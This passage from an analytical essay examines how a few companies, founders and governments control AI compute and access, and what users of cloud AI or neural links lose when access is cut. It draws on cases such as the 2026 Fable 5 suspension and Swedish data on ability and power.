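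The five owners compete hard with each other. By Emerson's rule, their 71% share is much less worrying than it would be if one company held it, provided that users can switch. But Marciniak points out that several apparently rival models may run on the same company's cloud, and that a customer who has adapted data, staff and security to one provider must spend heavily to leave. The figures support premise 1 of the proposal as far as hardware goes, because a few companies hold most of the means of running AI.

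### Labs that rent

The companies that own the best-known models mostly do not own the chips that run them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | Compute used, in H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
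| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Its parent's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Mostly its parent's, some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Mostly its own |

The figure for OpenAI is one of the firmest because the company disclosed how much electrical power its data centers had (1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025), which Epoch could convert into chips. A second method, based on OpenAI's cloud spending, gives a similar figure of 1.64 million. For Anthropic, Epoch relied on an OpenAI memo to investors that estimated its rival's capacity, and it widened the interval for that reason. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how those companies divide their chips between AI research and other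 uses, such as choosing which advertisements to show.

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working total at 12 to 16 million, depending on how long new chips take to install, so these developers used roughly 40 to 50% of it. The rest runs advertising systems, smaller models, scientific software and much else. In principle, that compute could go to ordinary people, but its owners would decide.

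These estimates are already old for such a fast-moving industry. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. More recent estimates would probably show a smaller gap between the two companies.

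Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made its reliance on rented compute unusually visible. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) had already found that cloud partners own "virtually all" of the compute that Anthropic and OpenAI use. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also its competitors, and that they might put their own needs first or learn enough about its business to compete with it better. All three have also invested in Anthropic and buy its products.

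Some large compute contracts are easy to end. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes an agreement in which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for data center capacity until May 2029. Either side can cancel it with ninety days' notice. Musk, who runs SpaceX, is the best-known advocate of linking minds to AI so that no company can monopolize it, yet his company could take a large block of compute away from a competitor within three months.

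Anthropic wants to depend less on these suppliers, but its plan doesn't involve owning much. Forlini reports that Anthropic will lease capacity in data centers that partners build and manage for it. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) compares the $482 million that Anthropic spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 with the $321.4 billion of leases that it had signed but not yet begun. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* summarizes one deal, in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company created to buy chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. That company would legally own the chips, and Broadcom has agreed to cover part of the loss if Anthropic stops paying.

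Owning the weights does not guarantee all of the income from them either. When Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic books the revenue and reportedly gives the cloud company about half of the gross margin. OpenAI used to receive 20% of Microsoft's revenue from products that run on OpenAI's models. Epoch reports that since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of the revenue when Microsoft hosts its models.

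The labs still have some leverage over their cloud suppliers. Cloud companies have built data centers relying on the labs' promises to pay, and a supplier that cut off Anthropic would lose a huge customer and damage its own investment. This mutual dependence protects the labs, but an individual subscriber has no comparable protection.

### Who votes the shares

Companies own most of the chips and model weights, and shareholders own the companies. In principle the shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the managers, but some shares carry many more votes than others.

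At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds shares with ten votes each, which give him a majority of the votes although he owns well under a fifth of the company. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have a similar arrangement at Alphabet, Google's parent, and together hold about half of the votes. Epoch estimates that Google and Meta together own around a third of the world's AI compute, so three people can decide most shareholder votes at the companies that own it. Oracle gives every share one vote, but its founder, Larry Ellison, owns roughly 40% of the shares. Amazon and Microsoft also have one vote per share and no majority holder, so outside investors have more influence. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors.

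Anthropic has gone further than most in separating votes from money. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, describes five classes of stock. The public buys Class A shares, which have one vote each. A single Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders control, has 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no right to profit. A single Class T share lets a trust of people with no financial stake elect a majority of the board. Business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have the same economic rights as Class A but almost no votes. Employees get Class E shares, which have no economic rights and can vote on only a few matters.

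Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. But if a majority of the founders can't agree, the founders' share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. That share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining.

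Anthropic placed 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, in a charitable fund, which implies about 17 billion shares in total. The founders' combined 1.7 billion or so would be roughly a tenth of the company, but together they hold about 61% of the votes. Each has 1.6% through ordinary shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and the rest comes from the special share. Lichtenberg reports that each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake and that they could give away even more without losing their say over the special share.

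A serious defence of this arrangement is that the founders and trustees can turn down a profitable but dangerous use of AI without fear that investors will replace them. Someone worried about concentrated power could reasonably prefer a company that answers to seven founders and a trust with a public purpose to one that answers only to investors. But a few people still hold the power, and even if they use it well, Pettit's objection to the kind master applies, because the people affected by their decisions cannot remove them.

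### Don't pension savers already own these companies?

Millions of people hold shares in Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft through pension and index funds, and they will share in the gains if AI makes capital enormously valuable. Ownership may therefore not seem concentrated. The management writer Peter Drucker made a broad version of this argument in *The Unseen Revolution* (1976), estimating that American workers already owned at least a quarter of the country's business equity through their pension funds. He called this pension fund socialism.

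The argument is right about income. A saver whose fund holds Microsoft shares receives part of Microsoft's profits, through dividends or a higher share price, and that could matter a great deal if wages fall. Many people have no pension savings, but that is a reason to spread share ownership more widely rather than an objection to it.

Pension savers have a much weaker claim to control of AI companies than to income from them. Honoré listed the right to income and the right to manage as separate parts of ownership, and a pension saver typically holds only the first. The fund is the legal shareholder, and a professional manager usually casts its votes. Even if savers told the managers how to vote, they could at best influence the directors. The directors choose the executives, who write the terms on which the AI answers, refuses or disconnects its users. A saver who is also a user has no more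 say over those terms than any other customer.

Savers could in theory combine, as Emerson suggested weaker parties should. At Amazon or Microsoft, a large enough coalition of funds could replace the board. At Anthropic, the public's shares can never exceed 49.9% of the votes, so the founders would win even if every pension fund voted against them. Zuckerberg can likewise outvote all of Meta's other shareholders for as long as he keeps his majority.

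Investors seem willing to accept unequal voting rights. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with unequal votes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with equal votes trailed by 2.4 points. Unequal votes may not cause the better returns, since the most promising companies can demand the most favourable terms. But savers who care mainly about their pensions have little reason to insist on a vote.

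Some investors have influence that doesn't come from votes. Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares that carry almost no votes, but Anthropic has to take their wishes seriously because it runs on their chips. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with equipment and has offered it financing, bought about $1 billion of its stock at the listing. A pension saver who owned the same kind of share would receive the income from it but would not have a supplier's influence.

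## What users keep when access is withdrawn

An owner's most direct power over a user is to stop supplying the service. How much this matters depends on what the user can still do afterwards. Cognitive augmentation here means any gain in what a person can do mentally, whether it lies in the brain or in an outside system. One way to compare kinds of augmentation is therefore a disconnection test, which means switching off the outside system and seeing what the person can still do.

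### Three kinds of augmentation

Some augmentation changes the brain permanently. Learning to read is one example, and no company can take it back. A drug or brain stimulation that improved someone's memory would also count if the improvement outlasted the treatment. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, thinks stimulation might speed up learning but doubts that a device could write a finished physical skill into the brain. A pianist's brain activity suits that pianist's own hands, muscles and years of practice, so copying it into another person's brain would not make that person a pianist.

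Someone can run an open-weight model on a device they own, within the limits of its hardware. Most chatbots today run on a provider's servers instead, so if the provider withdraws access, the user keeps only their unaided skills and whatever they learned while using the service.

| Kind of augmentation | What remains the day after support ends | What remains five years later | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
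| Lasting change in the brain | Nearly everything | Whatever practice and health preserve | Nobody, short of injuring the person |
| AI on a device the user owns | Everything, unless the device has to check in with a server | Less, as parts fail | A thief, a court, or a maker who built in a remote lock |
| AI on a provider's servers | Unaided skills | Unaided skills, perhaps improved by practice | The provider, its suppliers or a government |

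A brain implant could belong to either of the last two kinds, depending on where its software runs. The unsigned essay *Guaranteeing Agency in the Age of Neural Prosthetics* describes a fictional paralyzed engineer whose exoskeleton locks because a failed startup's licence server has stopped responding. It proposes running walking, grasping and speaking entirely on the device and using the cloud only for improvements. This seems sensible for artificial limbs, but it would not be enough for neural coupling to a frontier model, which needs a data center to run.

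### Why nobody can repossess a skill

Economists call skill inalienable because nobody can separate it from the person who has it. A bank can seize a surgeon's house but not her training. Oliver Hart and John Moore based a theory of lending on this fact in *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (1994). In their model, an entrepreneur borrows to buy assets for a project that needs her skill. She can't bind herself to keep working, so once she has the money she can threaten to quit unless the lender accepts a smaller repayment than she promised.

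Suppose the project earns 100 with the borrower, and the lender could sell the assets for 40 without her. If she can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, she never has to repay more than 40, whatever the contract says. A lender who foresees this will not lend more than 40. Inalienability therefore protects her but also limits how much she can borrow, so some good projects go unfunded.

When a user rents an ability, it is the provider who can threaten to withdraw it. Suppose a consultant earns 100 a year with an AI system and 30 without it. The 30 is her fallback, which is what she gets if she and the provider reach no agreement. A provider with no rivals could charge her up to 70. If a competitor's system would let her earn 90, her provider could charge only about 10 more than the competitor does.

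Her fallback can also change with use. If she stops practising and can earn only 10 alone after ten years, a provider without rivals could charge her up to 90, although the service is no better than before. This follows from Emerson's rule, because she has become more dependent on the provider. If she instead used the system to learn and could earn 50 alone, the most the provider could charge would fall to 50. A provider may therefore make more money from customers who hand over their work than from those who use the system to learn.

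People already depend on things they don't own. A surgeon can't operate without a hospital's equipment, but her training is still valuable, and she can take it to another hospital. Someone who relied on coupled AI for the reasoning itself would keep much less after losing access.

### How much of the output is the person's own

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate how fast people can make choices that matter to a task. They start with an advanced typist who types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which is the information in a yes-or-no choice between equally likely options. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits per second.

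Other activities have similar rates. A champion at solving the Rubik's cube blindfolded takes in one of roughly 2⁶⁵ arrangements in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits per second. A record-holder who memorized a shuffled pack of cards reached about 18. The fastest activities listed, reading and recognizing objects, reach 30 to 50. The senses collect around a billion bits per second.

Musk has said that people have "a bandwidth problem" because their fingers are too slow, and that Neuralink exists to solve it. Zheng and Meister predict that even through an implant, his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work just as well. They call the feeling that thought runs far ahead of speech "the Musk illusion".

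Suppose a coupled person spends 25 seconds forming a 50-word instruction, and the AI returns a 5,000-word report. Counting 5 bits per word, as for the typist, the person supplied 250 bits and the report contains 25,000, so her share is 1%. At the reading speeds Zheng and Meister give, reading it would take her roughly 9 to 15 minutes. If the system produced ten such reports a minute, she could check about one in a hundred.

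The 1% figure is crude and can't settle whose work the report is. A decision to start a company may be a single bit and matter more than every document that follows. In the strict mathematical sense, a program that always gives the same answer to the same instruction adds no information, because anyone with the program and the instruction could reproduce the answer. But the number of bits a person supplies does limit how finely she can steer the system. She can set the goal and reject some of the results, while the AI decides nearly everything else.

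More electrodes may not remove this limit. Jiang distinguishes the brain signals a device can decode from those the user has selected and approved as their own expression. A more sensitive device would also pick up words the user considered and rejected, or a mood they meant to keep private. The user would have more to confirm, and not necessarily a faster way to confirm it. A provider could save time by dropping the confirmation step, but it would then be hard to call the output the user's.

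Researchers dispute the rate. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives about 52 bits per second for cognition, 35 for speech and 18 for text. At 52, the person's share in the example rises to about 5%. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks but thought unconscious processes such as walking would have much higher rates. Jiang adds that all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so a faster inner stream of plans could exist. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering can overcome the limit.

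Matt Angle gives a different reply in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He works at Paradromics, which makes implants, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. He accepts a rate of 10 to 50 bits per second but argues that a device must record far more to find the few bits that matter, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a short number plate. He also thinks people want to act for themselves, and that letting an AI copilot control their movements reduces their agency. That is a good reason to build better implants for patients, but it has little bearing on who controls the AI.

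The example of a chief executive gives proponents of coupling a better argument. She may direct a hundred thousand employees with a few emails a day, at no more than 10 bits per second, so a low rate of choice is compatible with great power. But her power depends on her position, and she loses it when the board dismisses her. A coupled person's provider could take away their power in the same way by withdrawing access.

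### Implants whose makers ran out of money

The closest precedents for losing a neural link involve patients with medical implants. Second Sight, an American company, sold a retinal implant called the Argus II to people blinded by disease. A camera on a pair of glasses sent images to a processor worn by the patient, which stimulated electrodes in the eye. The company ran short of money, laid off most of its staff in 2020 and stopped supporting the device. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris counted more than 350 users worldwide in a 2022 investigation for the magazine IEEE Spectrum.

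*Guaranteeing Agency* exaggerates when it describes these patients as "left with dark, useless metal in their skulls". The implants were in their eyes, and no remote server controlled them, so a working device kept working until something broke, after which the patient could not count on a repair or a software fix. The Argus II passed the disconnection test on the first day but failed it gradually over the following years. Owning a device helps less than it seems to if only one company can maintain it. Zheng and Meister note that everyone who received such implants remained legally blind, so the patients lost a limited kind of vision, though some had come to rely on it.

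The other case concerns Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy. In 2010 she joined a trial of an implant made by NeuroVista, which recorded her brain activity and warned her when a seizure was likely, so that she could take medication in time. The company ran out of money, and about two years after the operation her doctors told her the device had to come out. She and her husband tried to buy it but failed. She was the last person in the trial to give hers up.

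For *How I Became Myself after Merging with a Computer* (2023), Frederic Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and Mark Cook interviewed a trial participant whose implant had been surgically removed. She had come to feel that she and the device were one, and she grieved for it after the surgery. The three argue that removing an implant from an unwilling patient may violate her human rights. This is one person's account, and not every participant in the trial felt as she did. The device only gave warnings and did none of her thinking, which suggests that losing a more closely integrated device could be worse.

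Neither company was trying to control its patients. They simply had no money left.

### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model for general use, in June 2026. On June 12, the company received a US government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

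The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning bypass their safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details, and that the only technique Anthropic had been shown exposed minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic is an interested party, but a US official did confirm that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

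The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the order. Some users got access back sooner. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 in late June.

Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Losing it probably had a modest direct effect on most customers, because Anthropic's other models and its competitors' stayed online. Customers lost the difference between Fable 5 and the next best system they could use. Someone whose neural link worked only with Fable 5 would have lost everything the link gave them, for almost three weeks and without warning.

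The government also came away from the episode with Anthropic's promise to give federal authorities its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to government priorities. Bove, citing Politico, writes that before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted a request to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. By Dahl's definition, the government probably had some power over Anthropic, though the company had been testing Fable 5 with officials before launch and might have agreed to more anyway.

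This complicates the claim that power lies with the owners of AI, since Anthropic owned the model and still had to switch it off. But linked users are no safer, because a government can cut off their access through the provider. The order singled out foreign nationals, and most of the people Musk hopes to link are not American.

There is also a case for letting governments do this. If a model could help attackers break into hospitals or power grids, people would want someone to be able to turn it off quickly. Anthropic itself supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases if the law sets out a transparent and fair process. The objection is to a power that officials can use within hours without giving reasons.

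### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a program in which software developers write code with the help of AI models from several companies. In August 2026, SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion in stock. On August 28, OpenAI announced it would end Cursor's access to its models. It proposed November 12, 76 days later, as the final date and said Cursor would get none of its future models in the meantime.

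OpenAI could withdraw its models from Cursor because its contract had a clause that applied if Cursor changed owners, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*. OpenAI said it did so because Musk's companies had broken earlier agreements. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Musk had admitted in court that xAI used OpenAI's output to train its own models. Cursor's co-founder, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI "to be neutral infrastructure for our business" and was talking to OpenAI about a solution, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*.

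Developers stood to lose little because they had good alternatives. Truell put OpenAI's share of Cursor's traffic at about 5%, and Anthropic promised more computing capacity for its models in Cursor. Developers could also connect their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor's chat and agent tools, though not to features such as autocomplete, and would pay separately for what they used.

The reason the developers faced disconnection is more worrying than the effect on them. They had done nothing wrong, but the company that made their tool had a new owner that was feuding with their supplier. A person with a neural link could be in the same position without signing a contract with either party.

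### Limits short of disconnection

Providers more often limit access than end it. When Fable 5 came back, subscribers on several plans could use it for up to half of their weekly allowance until July 7, and after that they had to buy credits, according to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*. Anthropic also added a filter that blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases, but warned that it would stop some legitimate coding requests too. The system passed each blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. This is a nuisance for someone typing requests, but someone who relied on the model as part of their thinking would become less capable partway through a thought.

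Other limits depend on who or where the user is. In July 2024, OpenAI began blocking connections to its API from China and other unsupported places. The German broadcaster DW reports that in 2026 OpenAI, like Anthropic, was asked to limit a new model, in this case by offering GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. Prices can also depend on the time of day. For part of 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek cut its prices by up to 75% during off-peak hours.

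Many of these limits have good reasons. Compute is scarce, and charging more at busy times is a reasonable way to share it. But the limits also mean that two people with identical implants could have very different abilities, depending on their nationality, subscription and time zone. That doesn't fit well with Musk's picture of billions of people contributing equally to "the sum of human will".

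### Would a provider cut off its own customers?

Providers need their customers, so few would choose to disconnect all of them. A provider with 100 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month would lose $2 billion a month in revenue by doing so.

Cutting off one subscriber costs the provider at most $20 a month, and less if compute is scarce, because the provider can sell the freed capacity to someone on a waiting list. But a subscriber who earns $5,000 a month with the service and would earn $3,000 without it loses $2,000 a month, a hundred times as much.

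For politics, small groups matter more than single customers. An owner who wanted to defeat a movement of a billion linked people could disconnect only the thousand who were organizing the others, giving up $20,000 a month in fees. The threat alone might be enough, because organizers who knew they could be disconnected might be more careful about what they said.

Defenders of the proposal can reasonably reply that a provider that visibly punished its critics would alarm its other customers and so lose more than the critics' fees. Rival companies might welcome the organizers, and a court might order the provider to reconnect them. Each answer depends on something outside the neural link, such as publicity, competition or law. Selective disconnection would be difficult where all of these are strong. They are weakest where one company dominates the market, where people can't tell a deliberate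 cut-off from a technical fault, or where the government wants the critics silenced.

Providers' need for customers didn't protect users in the actual cases either. Second Sight and NeuroVista had no money to continue. Anthropic wanted to keep serving Fable 5 but obeyed an order to stop. OpenAI was willing to give up its business with Cursor because it distrusted the new owner. None of these companies was trying to silence anyone, so the cases are little evidence of how often a provider would disconnect users for political reasons. They show that a customer can lose access even when the provider would rather keep them.

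### Is disconnection an injury?

If a link became part of someone's mind, cutting it might do more than end a service. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a mind can include things outside the body. They imagine Inga, who remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street, and Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks the address up in a notebook he always carries. They claim that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believes the museum is on 53rd Street even before he looks it up. They add that interfering with a person's surroundings may in some cases be as morally serious as interfering with the person.

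The law could treat disconnection very differently depending on whether it counts as ending a service or as an injury. A provider's terms usually let it suspend or end the service, so a disconnected customer may have no claim. Courts are generally much less willing to let a contract excuse a deliberate injury. If disconnection were an injury, a clause in the terms of service might not justify it.

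Whether AI would qualify is less clear. Clark and Chalmers ask that the outside resource be constantly available and easy to consult, and that the person trust it automatically. A neural link might meet these conditions better than a notebook, unless weekly usage limits kept interrupting access. They also suggest, more tentatively, that the person should have consciously accepted the information earlier. Otto wrote the address down himself, whereas an AI system would mostly supply conclusions its user had never considered. The argument therefore applies better to a store of someone's own memories than to a model's new reasoning.

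Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object to the extended mind theory on the grounds that being connected to a thinking process doesn't make something part of it. Another problem is that if a provider's AI model were part of the minds of millions of users, retiring an old version would injure all of them, and so would shutting down a dangerous one. Defenders could answer that the law already permits some injuries for good reason, as in surgery or self-defence. The provider or the government would still have to give its reasons, which most terms of service don't require.

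Lawmakers may not need to decide whether a neural link is part of the user's mind before restricting when a company can withdraw it. Some places already restrict when an electricity company may cut off a household that depends on medical equipment. These rules are based on the harm the patient would suffer, and they don't require the power supply to count as part of the patient's body. Lawmakers could protect people who depend on a neural link in the same way. Leggett's case suggests that the harm can be serious even if the device was never part of her mind.

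The extended-mind thesis also raises an objection to the disconnection test. Inga would do badly if somebody removed the part of her brain that stores memories, but nobody concludes that her memories are not her own. On this view, it is unfair to judge a coupled person by what they can do without the link. The objection succeeds against using the test to decide whether a person's thoughts are their own. The test is still valid as a measure of dependence, because a company can lawfully end a user's access when a subscription lapses but cannot lawfully switch off part of Inga's brain.

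## Cognitive ability and political power

People already differ in cognitive ability, so researchers can test premise 3 of the proposal, that ability brings power, by checking whether abler people gain more power. The best evidence comes from the Nordic countries, where for decades armies tested the cognitive ability of most young men. Government registers show which of those men later won office, ran a company or earned a high salary. Because the test came first, a powerful job can't have raised anyone's score. The main drawback is that the armies didn't test women.

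These studies usually state ability in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. One standard deviation is 15 points on an IQ test, and a person that far above average outscores about 84% of people. Sweden's army graded men's ability from 1 to 9, where each step is half a standard deviation.

### Who wins office

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) uses records on more than 200,000 people who ran for municipal or national office in Sweden between 1982 and 2010, about 50,000 of whom won. For men born between 1951 and 1980, it also uses army scores from a written reasoning test and from an interview in which a psychologist judged leadership potential.

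The average man scored 5.1 on reasoning. Men who ran for a municipal council and lost averaged 5.6, elected councillors 6.0, mayors 6.4 and members of parliament 6.7. Members of parliament scored about 0.84 standard deviations above the average man, or roughly 13 IQ points. Leadership scores rose in the same order.

Privilege could produce the same pattern, because wealthy parents can give a child both a good education and useful connections. Dal Bó and colleagues checked this by comparing politicians with their siblings. Elected politicians' lead over their siblings in reasoning was 70% as large as their lead over the population, so most of that lead can't come from anything the whole family shared. Councillors' fathers also had incomes much like everyone else's. Members of parliament were less representative, as 24% had a father in the highest occupational class, compared with 10% of the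 population.

Ability helped these politicians partly because parties and voters valued it. Swedish parties rank their candidates on a list, and seats go mostly to the names at the top. Abler candidates tended to rank higher, and this pattern was clearer in municipalities with close elections. For decades, voters have named competence among their top three reasons for choosing a party. A ruler who picks officials for loyalty would reward ability less, and Dal Bó and colleagues warn against extending their results from Sweden to the rest of the world.

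Even in Sweden, the ablest people do not govern. The table gives the average army scores and yearly earnings of several groups in 2011.

| Group | Reasoning score | Leadership score | Earnings, thousand kronor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 | 379 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
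| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |

Doctors score a point higher on reasoning than members of parliament and almost as high on leadership, but parliament makes the laws that doctors work under. The table shows that a group can be the most able in the country without having much say over other groups. It doesn't show that doctors tried to become politicians and failed, since most presumably never wanted to.

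An able man is also unlikely to gain political power himself. In Sweden, even a man with an IQ of 130 will almost certainly never sit in parliament. The country has about seven million adults and 349 members of parliament, so the average adult has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being a member at any given time. Suppose members' scores follow the same bell curve as everyone else's, shifted up by 0.84 standard deviations. A man of average ability then has a chance of about 1 in 28,000, and a man with an IQ of 130 has a chance of about 1 in 5,300, which is more than five times higher.

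### Who runs companies

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, used the same army records for 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company (more than about $1.3 billion in assets) outscored 83% of men in cognitive ability and 92% in noncognitive ability, which army psychologists judged, and was taller than 74%.

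Adams and colleagues then estimated how much each trait contributed to a man's chance of becoming a chief executive. Noncognitive ability had 58% of the weight, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. By their estimate, an extra centimetre of height helped about as much as 0.9 of an IQ point. Height may partly reflect good health in childhood, but it is hard to see how being taller would itself make someone a better manager.

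For every large-company chief, more than 100 male managers had a better combination of traits than the median chief but did not reach that position during the seven years. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits seem necessary for reaching the top but not sufficient. The traits also explain little of the pay gap. Large-company chiefs earned about 12 times as much as men outside the elite professions, and still earned 9.7 times as much after allowing for all three traits.

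In family companies, ownership can take the place of ability. Chief executives who had founded or inherited a family firm scored about half a standard deviation lower on the army's cognitive tests than chief executives of companies that no family controlled. Founders may have had strengths that the tests didn't measure, and heirs may have learned the business at home. But heirs face less competition for the job than outsiders do, because they compete only with a few relatives.

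### Who earns the most

The proposal would be stronger if income kept rising with ability all the way to the top, but researchers disagree about whether it does. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, linked the army test scores of 59,000 Swedish men to their later wages. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. Linköping University (2023) reports that differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament were also unrelated to ability.

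Luck could produce this result. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains a model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which simulated people repeatedly attempt something, and each success makes the next more likely. Very skilled people are rare and would have succeeded anyway, so early luck adds little to their results. Moderately skilled people are common, so the few who get a run of early luck make up most of those at the top.

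Studies of Finland and Norway have not reproduced the Swedish result. Terviö's (2023) draft note *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* repeated the analysis for Finnish men and found that average ability rose ever more steeply towards the top of the earnings scale. *Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024) found the same in Finland and Norway. According to its abstract, quoted in Cowen's (2024) *IQ matters more at the very top*, the study covered more than 350,000 men in each country, and the top 1% of earners were one standard deviation above median earners in ability.

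Nobody has explained the difference. Terviö considered whether the countries record business income differently or whether future top earners in Sweden took the test less seriously, but he could not confirm either. The Finnish and Norwegian samples are much larger than the Swedish one, whose top 1% is only about 590 men. Adams and colleagues also found that Swedish chief executives' pay rises almost in a straight line with their traits. A general plateau therefore seems doubtful.

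The dispute matters less for premise 3 than it might seem, since top earners in all three countries are only about one standard deviation above the middle. Terviö found that the average Finnish man in the top 1% of earnings scored at about the 80th percentile, so roughly a fifth of the men tested did better. A plateau would not have shown that ability is useless to high earners, because average ability among people with a given income can level off while abler people still earn more on average.

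### Income and wealth

The rival thesis is about capital rather than salary, and *Do you have to be smart to be rich?* (Zagorsky, 2007) found no statistically detectable relationship between IQ and wealth in a long-running US survey of people born between 1957 and 1964. IQ was related to income. With other factors held constant, each extra IQ point went with $234 to $616 more income a year, so 30 points would correspond to about $7,000 to $18,500. *Smart and rich?*, a Macmillan textbook figure, gives the number of people as 7,403 and the correlation between test score and income as 0.30, which means that scores account for about 9% of the variation in income.

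That result probably understates the effect of ability on wealth. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2008), Zagorsky attributed more than $2,200 of net worth to each additional year of schooling beyond a certain point. If able people stay in school longer, some of their advantage is counted as an effect of schooling. The people in the survey were also only in their forties, and many had yet to inherit anything.

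Still, a more able person can easily earn more without owning enough capital to matter for AI. Someone who earned an extra $18,500 a year and saved all of it for forty years would have $740,000 before interest, enough for a comfortable retirement but far too little to influence a data center company.

### Can a leader be too clever?

Some evidence suggests that a large lead in ability could reduce a person's influence. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, by the psychologists John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Keith Simonton (2017), compares the IQ scores of 379 mid-level managers in multinational companies with ratings of their leadership. Allowing for personality, age, sex, company and country, the researchers found that ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. Simonton had predicted such a peak decades earlier, reasoning that people follow someone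 a little cleverer than themselves but struggle to understand someone far cleverer.

The study measured how managers came across, which is only one part of power, and 379 people is a small sample for locating a peak. Simonton's reasoning also may not apply to neural coupling. A person linked to an AI system could use it to explain ideas simply, and if everyone else had the link too, followers would keep up with leaders. Still, the study makes it unsafe to assume that a person ten times as able would be ten times as persuasive.

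### Why these results don't extend to a tenfold gain

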